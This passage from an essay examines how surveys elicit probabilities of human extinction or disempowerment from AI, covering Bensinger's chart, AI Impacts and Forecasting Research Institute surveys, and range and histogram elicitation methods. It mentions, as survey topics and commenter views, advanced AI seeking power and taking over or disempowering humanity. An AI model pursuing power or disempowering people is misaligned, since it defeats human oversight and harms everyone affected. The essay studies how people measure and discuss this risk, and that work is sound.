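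The second row of marks records what Friedman and Zeckhauser call the range of reasonable opinion, and a real respondent can evidently report it separately from a personal estimate. But the same respondent doesn't always distinguish the two. On governments, the commenter writes that "10-90% is my probability for now, with a wide distribution", which describes only the commenter's own belief. Bensinger had received answers of this kind in his 2021 survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, and left one respondent off the graph for giving intervals. On the 2023 chart, someone who marks three columns for a claim might be describing their own uncertainty or the range of views they consider reasonable, and readers can tell which only if the respondent used the key carefully.

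The key was easy to miss. One person couldn't read the chart at first because they hadn't seen the key at the top, and warned that anyone zooming in on a phone would probably have the same trouble. Another added differences in brightness because the colours alone were hard to distinguish. A reader who misses the key will most naturally read several marks in a row as a spread or range, which is the mistake that turned under 1% into 5.25%.

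Respondents also had to decide who counts as "reasonable and informed". One asked whether Bensinger had a rough number of people in mind, and said that fewer than 1,000 people, and possibly fewer than 100, would qualify under the definition they had used. Another respondent might include every journalist and civil servant who had read a few books on AI. That respondent would probably mark more columns, even if the two agreed about which arguments were good. So an analyst shouldn't compare the widths of these ranges across respondents unless they had the same group in mind.

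The second kind of mark is still useful when two people talk. The commenter at under 1% and someone at 10% could look for the assumption on which they differ. With someone at 50%, the commenter would first have to accept that a sensible person could hold that view. Wood suggests that people compare charts, look for surprising differences and then find out how each person reached their view.

### Audrey Tang's "by 2035 but not by 2100"

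Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, put over 99% on STEM+ AI existing by 2035 and under 1% on its existing by 2100. On the usual reading, these answers are inconsistent, because anything built by 2035 will also have been built by 2100. One commenter asked whether this was a contradiction, but later withdrew the question.

Another guessed that, because Bensinger defines STEM+ AI by comparison with the best human scientists, a machine that qualifies in 2035 might no longer qualify in 2100 if the scientists improve enough. Tang confirmed this and added that she expected a shift towards AI systems that help people work together. She took "exist by 2100" to mean that in 2100 there would be an AI better than the scientists of that year.

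The person who guessed correctly still found the view "extremely wild", but it is at least coherent. A survey company that ran automatic checks would probably have thrown out Tang's answers as careless, or quietly corrected them. Bensinger could have prevented the confusion by using a fixed standard, for example by asking whether anyone will have built, before 2100, an AI that outperforms the best scientists of 2023.

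### Other trouble with the wording

Several claims combine questions that a respondent might want to answer differently. The claim that the first STEM+ AI will disempower humanity within three months is about both speed and whether the AI is on our side. One respondent pointed this out and proposed asking instead for the probability of a fast takeover given STEM+ AI, or given STEM+ AI that is also misaligned. The same person asked whether a takeover by a friendly AI, leading to "an at-least-okay utopia", would count as disempowerment. Someone sure of such a takeover could answer above 99% or below 1%, depending on whether it counts.

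Another respondent had to define disempowerment for themselves before answering. By their definition, humanity stays in power as long as most governments still collect taxes and spend them on things like roads and hospitals, and at least half of the world's energy goes towards ends that particular people want. The respondent also mentions a stricter definition, which requires people to use their power mostly to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and says that humanity has never been in power by that standard.

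The claim about a universe without humans is more ambiguous still. A commenter imagines that an AI-only future has a 1% chance of being great and is otherwise mediocre, while a future with humans has a 40% chance of being great and is otherwise mediocre. What is the probability that the AI-only future goes about as well, or better? One could say 1%, the chance that it is great. But two mediocre futures are about as good as each other, and if the two outcomes are independent, the AI-only future does at least as well with probability

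0.01 + 0.99 × 0.60 = 60.4%

So people with the same beliefs could place a mark near the left edge of the chart or in the middle, depending on how they read the claim. The commenter in the table may have left every column open for this claim because people could read it in many ways, rather than because the commenter thought the evidence was weak.

A smaller complaint was that the opening claim is phrased negatively. People who think STEM+ AI is possible have to mark a low probability that it is impossible, and anyone who misreads "impossible" as "possible" will answer over 99% instead of under 1%. When Tang summarised her chart in words, she wrote instead that STEM+ AI is physically possible.

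Commenters also disagreed about what the definition of STEM+ AI leaves out. One objected that a system could beat every scientist without having goals, running continuously or remembering anything between sessions, and that developers would have to add such features deliberately. Another replied that in practice these systems will either seek power themselves or soon lead to systems that do. Much of the disagreement about disempowerment probably depends on whether this is true, but none of the twelve claims covers it. Another commenter proposed a claim that the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety will grow tenfold by 2030. In their experience, people who aren't worried about AI expect far more investment in safety before very capable systems arrive.

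### Who answered, and what they learned

Bensinger offered the chart as a conversation-starter, and his note contains no tally of answers. A user called Tetraspace made a web version of the chart, and someone else made a black-and-white copy to print for meetups. The maker of the spreadsheet added a way to compare recorded answers and planned to collect charts from X, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

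Even a complete collection would be very weak evidence of how common any view is. People chose whether to take part, and they mostly heard about the chart from Twitter or LessWrong, where interest in AI risk is unusually high. Nobody knows how many saw it without filling it in. If 40% of the collected charts put disempowerment at under 1%, we still wouldn't know what share of AI researchers, or even of LessWrong users, would do the same.

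Answering in public may also change the answers. Bensinger put his own completed chart behind a link and warned that looking at it might anchor people's answers to his. But respondents posted their charts in the same thread, where later respondents could see them. Many also used names that friends and employers would recognise, which gave them a reason to avoid embarrassing marks, particularly about which opposing views they would call reasonable.

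A single chart can still be good evidence that somebody holds a particular combination of views. Tang thought that AIs would be able to disempower humanity within ten years of STEM+ AI but wouldn't do it. She is neither a doomer nor one of the sceptics in Wood's list of tribes, who think AI systems are mindless number crunchers.

Her chart also started the kind of discussion Bensinger wanted, and it led to an argument about how fast governments react, on which there is at least some evidence. A worried commenter said the biggest disagreement between them was over Tang's confidence about alignment and about governments. Tang answered that policymakers and AI companies were coordinating more on evaluating risks, and that her experience with pandemics suggested governments act quickly once a specific harm becomes real. The commenter agreed that people were becoming more aware of the risk, but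 thought they had much more to do to bring it below, say, 10%, and didn't expect them to manage it in time.

The marks don't include reasons, so people had to ask for them. One reader noticed that Bensinger's own mark was at about 90% for technical research being less useful than policy work, and found this a little worrying from someone at an organisation known for technical research. The reader asked whether Bensinger thought there was too little time left or had lost hope that the research would succeed at all, since either belief would have led to the same mark.

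## Surveys that ask each person for one number

Several organisations have surveyed AI researchers and forecasters more systematically than Bensinger did with his chart, and journalists often quote the results. Most of the surveys below asked each respondent for a single number. A few asked people to divide 100% among outcomes, and one asked how confident people were in their numbers. None asked each respondent to spread credence over several possible probabilities of a catastrophe.

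### Dividing 100% among outcomes

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One of its questions starts from the assumption that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. The table combines the medians for 2016, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), with the means for 2022, from Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*

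| Long-run effect on humanity | 2016 median | 2022 mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 14% |
| Total | 80% | 99% |

The medians add up to only 80% because the person with the middle answer on one row is usually not the person with the middle answer on another, so the column of medians isn't any one respondent's view. The means would add up to exactly 100% if they weren't rounded.

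Each person's five numbers are credences in five outcomes, not a spread of credence across possible probabilities for one outcome. C, from the argument about equal means, is sure that the probability of extinction is 10%, while D is split evenly between 1% and 19%. If both take "extremely bad" to mean extinction and expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive, both write 10% in the bottom row and have nowhere to record the difference. To collect a spread, AI Impacts would have to ask how much credence each person puts on the probability of the "extremely bad" outcome being under 1%, 1 to 10%, and so on.

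In 2022 the median probability given for the worst outcome was 5%, but the mean was 14% because a minority gave very high numbers. Grace reports that 9% of respondents gave at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. Those 9% account for at least 4.5 percentage points of the mean. She also warns against reading "median 5%" as "5% of researchers expect disaster", since nearly half gave 10% or more.

We can learn things from the five numbers that we can't learn from a p(doom). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. About 64% of them gave non-zero probabilities to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put at least 5% on the extremely bad outcome. Sorting these people into optimists and doomers would be misleading.

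A more recent study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, published in June 2026, has the same structure. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and spread probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed over a million people, cost over $100 billion or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, which is a much lower bar than extinction. IDM interprets the spread across levels as uncertainty about how bad the harm would be. The spread doesn't show how firmly an expert who put 15% on "catastrophic" held to that 15%.

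AI Impacts also collected distributions over dates. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. So collecting a whole distribution from each person doesn't remove the effects of wording, and designers of spread questions should expect similar effects.

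### Three wordings for extinction

"Extremely bad" could cover disasters short of extinction, so AI Impacts added more explicit questions in 2022. It asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one wording chosen at random. The wordings named different causes or periods.

| What causes it | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
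|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave higher numbers in both years. The gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. No one saw both wordings, so no one contradicted themselves, but a person who would answer 5% to one and 10% to the other doesn't have a very settled estimate.

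Everyone who completed the survey answered two related questions, because the five-outcome question went to all of them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the similar medians as a sign that the finding is robust. The paired answers could also show how far each person's number moves when the question changes. That would be a very rough measure of individual uncertainty, because the five-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist and the extinction questions don't.

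### The answers of December 2024

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the project wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question about AI advances. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same figures, rounded.

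The median had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. This can happen when many people answer with round numbers. Suppose 49 people out of 100 say 10% or more and the other 51 say 5% or less, many of them exactly 5%. The median is 5%. If two people move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, though the other 98 haven't changed their answers. The rise in the median is therefore weaker evidence of growing alarm than it looks.

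Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers and reported its results in the same way. More than four in ten gave at least 10% to an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* Counting people at or above a threshold hides even more than a median does. D counts as giving at least 10% despite having half of their credence on 1%, while somebody certain of 9% doesn't count.

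The wording also tends to change when people repeat these figures. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the AI Impacts median as roughly a one-in-ten chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep developing it. The survey question also covers permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive, and it doesn't mention continued development.

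About 90% of the people invited didn't respond. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 report, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried researchers may still have responded more often than unworried ones in the same group. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

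### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the one that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. It asked superforecasters, subject experts and members of the public how probable human extinction was from AI, nuclear war and other causes. Participants received background material, including earlier expert estimates where there were any, and the experts debated before giving their final answers. These are the median probabilities of extinction from AI:

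| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| General public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but about eight times for 2100. IDM reports that the tournament put the risk this century "near 3 per cent", a figure that leaves out the superforecasters.

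Disagreement within each group was far greater than the gap between the groups' medians. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest answer for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The spread was wide even without the most extreme answers. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, 5% of the experts and superforecasters gave less than about one in a million and another 5% gave more than 37%.

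### Percentages, odds and the choice of bands

The tournament's organisers also tested how much the public's answers depended on the format of the question. When college graduates gave percentages in the usual way, their median estimate for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. When the organisers asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very improbable events, the median was 1 in 30 million.

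It isn't entirely clear which risk the lower figure, 1 in 30 million, is for. Grace and colleagues describe the experiment as about AI and say that the answers were "nearly six orders of magnitude apart". But 5% is 1.5 million times as high as the lower figure, which is slightly more than six orders of magnitude. The public's 2% for AI is 600,000 times as high, which fits "nearly six" better, though the effect is enormous either way.

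The organisers changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether the odds or the examples made the difference. Four groups would be enough to find out, with percentages and odds each tested with and without examples. The experiment also doesn't show that the lower number is better. Superforecasters, who have much more practice with probabilities than most people, put extinction from AI alone at 0.38%.

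Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them from some of this effect. They also doubt that more examples would radically lower the researchers' answers, because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. This second argument is weak, because people who already worry about AI are also more likely to have spent time thinking about it.

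This experiment suggests that where the probability bands fall could change people's answers a lot. B's questionnaire had only one band below 1%. Answers of 0.9% and 1 in 30 million would both fall in it, although the first is 270,000 times as high. More than half of the superforecasters would have put their single number there. To tell these people apart, a designer could add boundaries at, say, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

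Respondents who see such a list may conclude that very low probabilities are serious answers, as the examples in the experiment may have suggested, and might then move credence downwards. A list with only one band below 1% could have the opposite effect, because someone with no firm view might choose the middle of whatever list they see.

Misplacing credence within the bottom band hardly affects the mean for someone like B. If all of B's credence on "under 1%" belonged at 1 in 30 million, the mean would fall from 14.3% to 14.25%. But for a sceptic who puts everything in that band, using the midpoint gives a mean of 0.5%, which would be 150,000 times too high if the credence belonged at 1 in 30 million.

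*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' general extinction question and asked each person to pick one band of probability. Before the event, the median answer was the 40 to 60% band, whereas the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, who could write any number, had a median of 5%. The paper lists the bands as one possible reason for the gap, along with the self-selected audience, an addition to the wording and more than two years of AI progress. The audience probably explains much of the gap, since people choose whether to attend an event on AI and extinction. To isolate the effect of the bands, a designer would have to give two different lists of bands to random halves of the same sample.

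### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public and checks their forecasts as events unfold. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round that opened in April 2026. The median expert thought there was a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028 and the public 2037.

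In late spring the institute also asked how probable it was that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A consistent respondent must give this at least as high a probability as human extinction from AI over the same period, so answers will naturally be higher than those to the tournament's question. Comparison with AI Impacts is harder because its question covers a permanent loss of human power even if nobody is killed, which the panel's question does not, and probably excludes a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity but leaves the rest to recover, which the panel's question includes.

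A percentage can easily lose its meaning, as has already happened with the panel. The institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then restored the original wording after criticism. An expert might answer 23% because they think there is roughly a one-in-four chance of progress so rapid that everybody agrees on it, or because they are certain that 2030 will look mixed and expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

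### Disagreement is not a spread

Readers can also mistake a chart of many people's answers for a picture of one person's uncertainty. In 2016 AI Impacts asked whether an argument about an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. On this argument, AI systems that do nearly all research would soon make technological progress more than ten times faster. Each respondent picked one of five bands:

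| Probability that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 26% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 81–100% | 12% |

The percentages on the right of the table are shares of people. Every respondent might have been quite sure of their own band, even though the table looks just like B's spread and one could calculate a mean of about 43% from it.

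Single numbers reveal little about individual uncertainty. Imagine two groups of 100 people. In one, 50 are certain that the probability of extinction is 1% and 50 are certain that it is 19%. In the other, everyone is like D.

| | 50 sure of 1%, 50 sure of 19% | 100 people like D |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a request for one number | Half say 1%, half say 19% | Everyone says 10% |
| Mean answer | 10% | 10% |
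| Average credence on 1% and on 19% | 50% each | 50% each |
| Mean answer after a finding that favours 19% by 4 to 1 | 10% | 15.4% |

A pollster who asks each person for one number would report deep division in the group of certain people and perfect agreement in the group like D. But the members of the group like D are unsure, and only they would change their answers after the research finding. Both groups have the same average credence, so the average can't be used to tell them apart. An analyst needs each person's spread to work out how much of the variation lies between people and how much within them.

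The superforecasters' estimates spanned a factor of 100 billion. That range could come from people who are each unsure by a factor of a thousand or from people who are each settled on a different figure, and real groups are surely a mixture. Many of the superforecasters must be far from what the evidence supports, given how widely they disagree. This should make all of them less sure of their estimates, but the range doesn't show that it has.

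Published margins of error don't measure individual uncertainty either. For the 2023 question on AI advances, with 1,321 answers, the mean of 16.2% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 17.4%. This interval measures how precisely the sample estimates the mean for similar researchers. With four times as many answers, it would be half as wide, even if nobody had become surer. Grace and colleagues similarly warn that the interval for their date forecasts is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, not because respondents agreed more.

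### Two surveys of safety researchers

Two surveys published in 2021 give some sense of what respondents would have liked to add to their numbers. In May that year Bensinger wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. His *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports how likely they thought it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median was 20% for a loss caused by too little technical safety research, and 30% for a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

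Many respondents said their numbers were uncertain or unstable, or might change with more thought. Those remarks are in a spreadsheet, but the chart shows only a point for each person. The respondent whom Bensinger left off the chart gave 10 to 50% for too little research and 10 to 90% for unintended behaviour. Both ranges contain the group's median, and the second contains nearly every view that people seriously argue about.

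Some of the instability came from the wording of the question. One person answered 50% on unintended behaviour but said a narrower reading of the question would lower it to about 15%. Another answered 96% and would have said 85% if careless deployment didn't count as unintended. A spread from either of them would have mixed uncertainty about the future with uncertainty about what the question meant, so survey designers should settle the wording before asking people how uncertain they are.

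The other survey did measure confidence. In August 2020 three researchers sent a questionnaire to 135 specialists in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five named scenarios, such as a hostile superintelligence or a war, plus "other scenarios". The median for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5%, but respondents disagreed a great deal. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more.

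Respondents also rated their confidence in these estimates from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as one can be about the probabilities of a fair die). The median rating was 2. This is direct evidence that individual specialists were unsure, which disagreement among them could not have established.

Still, a rating of 2 can't be turned into a spread. Someone who says 10% with a confidence of 2 might mean "probably between 5 and 20%" or "anywhere from 1 to 60%", so an analyst can't calculate how that person should respond to new evidence. The labels also don't fit some people. A specialist who had studied the scenarios for years and concluded that nobody could know their probabilities would hardly have answered at random, but wouldn't feel as sure as they do about a die either. The ratings also concern how a catastrophe would happen if one did, and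 a person could be very unsure about that but quite sure that the overall risk was tiny.

### People who decline to answer

In 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers. The most pessimistic were three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology, who put the risk at 60 to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group declined to give an estimate because they thought far too little was known.

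People who decline to give a number may differ from people who answer, so leaving them out can bias the average. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has refused to give an exact probability of extinction from AI, though he has said it is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. If sceptics like him refuse more often than worried people do, the average of the remaining answers will be too high.

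Refusals can make a survey's results much less certain. If 15 of 50 experts decline to answer and 20 of the other 35 put the risk below 5%, then 57% of those who answered gave a number below 5%. Among all 50, the share could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the 15 would have gone that low, to 70%, if all of them would have.

An expert may refuse to give a number for reasons other than being very unsure. They may share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a number would have no basis, or they may have a number in mind and prefer not to see it in a newspaper. The August 2020 questionnaire sensibly dealt with one kind of refusal by asking people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

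Asking for a spread instead of a single number may get answers from these people, since they could put some credence on every band, but their answers may depend on how the designer divides the bands. An expert with no idea how to weight the bands may put 25% on each of B's four, which gives a mean of 27.6%. If the designer splits "under 1%" into four narrower bands, equal weights on the resulting seven give a mean of about 16%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about AI. The questionnaire should therefore have a box for "I can't estimate this", and the analyst should report how many people ticked it.

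## Asking the public for a range or a histogram

People who refuse to give a single probability of human extinction from AI might agree to give a range or a histogram, if they can answer that kind of question. Studies on topics other than AI have tried both formats with ordinary people. Economists let older Americans give a range for their own chance of developing dementia, and several teams had online workers build histograms by sorting virtual balls into bins.

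### Dementia risk in three questions

The Health and Retirement Study, the American survey whose longevity answers Hudomiet and Willis modelled, normally asks for a single "percent chance" from 0 to 100. If somebody gives a range, the interviewer asks for one value instead. For *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) added extra questions about dementia for a random part of the 2016 sample. They chose dementia partly because people can look up their personal risk of heart disease or breast cancer online but not their risk of dementia, so many respondents would probably be unsure.

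Interviewers first asked for the percent chance of developing dementia "sometime in the future". They then asked whether the answer was exact or the respondent had rounded or approximated. Anyone who had rounded tried again without rounding, and could give a range if they were uncertain. Interviewers offered three examples: "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent".

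People who said "don't know" could also give a range if they meant they were unsure of the chances. Another 6.5% answered the opening question with a range unprompted, and the interviewer recorded it before asking for a single number.

The respondents were aged 50 or over, lived outside nursing homes and had no diagnosis of dementia. Of these, 1,255 gave usable answers. The table also splits them by their first answer.

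| After the follow-up questions | Everyone | First said 0% | First said 50% | Other first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer was exact | 35% | 73% | 28% | 27% |
| It was rounded, and they gave a new single number | 14% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| They gave a range or were unsure of the chances | 47% | 16% | 48% | 54% |
| Unclear | 4% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Number of people | 1,255 | 206 | 233 | 816 |

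So nearly half of these people had no precise probability to report, though most of them had given one when asked in the usual way. Over 60% had an imprecise probability for at least one of the related questions about dementia, nursing homes and insurance. Confusion probably doesn't explain this, since more educated people were more likely to hold a range, and scores on a test of cognitive ability made no clear difference.

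The median range was 20 percentage points wide. A tenth of the ranges were 10 points wide or less, and a tenth were 80 points or more. Two of the three examples in the question were 20 points wide and the other was 10, and over 60% of the people who gave ranges chose a width of exactly 10 or 20. The examples may have influenced them, or they may just like round numbers. A survey on AI should vary the examples between respondents to find out. "Less than 20 percent" would be a particularly bad example in such a survey, because it includes the median answer of almost every group that has estimated the risk.

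A person's first number was also a poor guide to their range. Among those who gave a number and then a range, the number was at the middle of the range for only 11% and outside it for 31%. Giustinelli and colleagues assume that the later answer is the true belief and the first was a hasty approximation. But they acknowledge that the follow-up questions could also have made people change their minds. The order of the answers may also matter. Of the 78 people who volunteered a range first, over 90% then gave a number inside it, although people who volunteer ranges may just be more careful.

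First answers tended to be too high when the later answer was very low. Eight people whose later answer was exactly 0% had first answered 16% on average. That sample is far too small to rely on, but an error like that would matter a great deal for estimates of AI extinction risk, as the persuasion tournament's test of percentages against odds suggests.

Some of the imprecision came from respondents not knowing whether they would develop dementia. The interviewers asked one group how likely they were to buy long-term care insurance, then asked them to answer again as if they knew whether they would develop dementia. The share of imprecise answers fell from 42% to 25% when they supposed they wouldn't develop it, and to 17% when they supposed they would. A second group answered the same questions about entering a nursing home, and the share fell from 46% to about a quarter in both cases. This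 fits Pearl's account, in which being unsure of a probability means being aware of other things that would change it. But fatigue may explain part of the fall, because the hypothetical questions came later and respondents could avoid the follow-ups by calling their answer exact.

In a similar question about AI, we could ask B for a range, then for a second range assuming researchers had found a reliable way to control very capable systems. If the second range was much narrower, we'd know that most of B's uncertainty was about whether researchers would find one.

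### What "50%" means

When surveys ask for a percent chance, the answers cluster on multiples of 5 and 10, and especially on 50, a pattern survey researchers call heaping. Some people have a precise figure in mind and round it for simplicity, while others have only a vague range in mind and pick a round number within it. An analyst who sees an answer of 10% can't tell whether the respondent rounded up from 8% or meant "somewhere under 30%".

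The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that some people who answer 50% mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of "I really don't know". *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) tested this on Americans' answers to survey questions about the stock market from 1999 to 2001. Respondents imagined investing $1,000 in a mutual fund and gave the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later. They then gave the percent chance that the investment would be worth more than each of four amounts.

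Suppose someone says that the lowest possible value is $600 and the highest $1,100. The survey then asks for the chance that the investment will be worth over $500. The answer should be close to 100%, so someone who says 50% can't be using the same beliefs for both questions. Gouret treated such large contradictions as a sign that the percentage carried no information. He allowed for people who use "lowest possible" loosely, and made no assumption about the shape of their probability distributions.

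At least 65% of the 50% answers were uninformative, but these made up at most 70% of all the uninformative answers he identified. The rest were mainly other multiples of 5. In 2008 the Health and Retirement Study had tried to deal with the problem by asking people who answered 50% to a stock-market question whether they thought a rise and a fall equally likely or were just unsure. That follow-up question misses people who are just as unsure but give another answer, such as 30%.

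*On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys* (Gouret, 2016) also applied the method to questions about income and Social Security benefits. On each topic, more than half of the answers of 50% stood for a wide range of probabilities, as did many answers at other multiples of 10. If a person's lowest and highest values imply a 90% chance of something but the person answers 60%, their belief covers at least the range from 60 to 90%. Younger people were more likely to give such rough answers about the benefits they would receive at 70, which makes sense because they had longer to wait. A question about AI over the whole century might well produce even rougher answers.

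In the dementia study, people who first said 50% were slightly less likely to be imprecise than people who gave other non-zero answers, and their ranges were no wider, so the study doesn't support singling out 50% as a sign of doubt. It also doesn't support the assumption in Hudomiet and Willis's model that 0% is a sign of doubt, since 73% of the people who said 0% called it exact.

The two studies measured imprecision differently. Gouret looked for contradictions, whereas Giustinelli and colleagues relied on what people said about their own answers, and someone with no idea could still call their answer "exact". Their topics also differed, and people may know less about the stock market than about dementia in their own family. Either way, a survey on AI should ask everyone the follow-up question, including people who answer 5% or 10%.

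### A hundred balls in ten bins

A range doesn't show how likely the different values inside it are. To learn that, survey designers usually ask for a histogram, a chart that divides the possible values into bins and shows how much probability belongs in each. Economists have filled in histograms for decades in the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's Survey of Professional Forecasters, and ordinary consumers fill them in for the New York Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Expectations. *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* compares the New York survey's method with a pair of sliders for the mean and the variance.

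A poster by Hu and Simmons (2020), *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?*, describes two common kinds of screen. In the Distribution Builder, respondents stack markers in the bins. If there are 100 markers, each stands for 1%. In SPIES, respondents set a slider for each bin. Software can ensure that the percentages add up to 100% on either screen.

It's hard to know whether a histogram matches what somebody believes. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, addressed this by controlling what people saw. They asked 619 adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine a huge bag of ping pong balls numbered from 1 to 10. They then showed them the numbers on 100 of the balls, each for 0.6 seconds, and asked them to predict another 100 balls from the same bag. The best prediction was the mix of numbers they had just seen.

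One group clicked buttons to place 100 virtual balls in ten bins, with one bin for each number. Another group imagined the new balls lined up from the smallest number to the largest and gave the number on the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th. Goldstein and Rothschild read the same seven values off the first group's histograms and measured how far each answer was from the correct one.

| | Placing balls in bins | Direct questions |
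|---|---|---|
| Average error, on the scale from 1 to 10 | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average shift when the same numbers appeared in another order | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Actual content of ranges meant to hold 80% of the balls | 82% | 48% |

Only about 40% of the people who answered the direct questions gave values that never decreased, though they were supposed to order the balls from smallest to largest. Even after Goldstein and Rothschild discarded everyone else's answers, the average error was 26% larger than with the histograms, although the group averages were then equally accurate. The histogram therefore helps most when an analyst needs each person's own beliefs, as an analyst of spreads in AI surveys would.

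The result shows that people with no special training can reproduce a distribution as a histogram quite accurately. But the task suited the tool unusually well, since people saw 100 numbers and then placed 100 balls. Goldstein and Rothschild also point out that they tested memories only minutes old, while people base real decisions on things they saw weeks or months ago. Beliefs about AI extinction come from arguments and news stories, and there are no past cases to count.

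### Five formats compared

*Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys* (Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller, 2021) reports a similar experiment with about 3,600 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw 100 results from imaginary local elections, each for about half a second, and then described the distribution of results in one of five formats. The results came from one of four distributions, which were either narrow or wide and either symmetric or lopsided. The main analysis used the roughly 60% of participants who passed both attention checks, but including the others didn't change the ranking of the formats.

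The five-question format comes from Charles Manski, one of the economists behind the dementia study. Respondents give the most likely value, a lower and an upper bound, and then the probabilities that go with the two bounds.

Leemann and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the answers in each group and measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. With bins, if p is the true share in a bin and q the reported share, the divergence is

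p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + pₙ ln(pₙ/qₙ)

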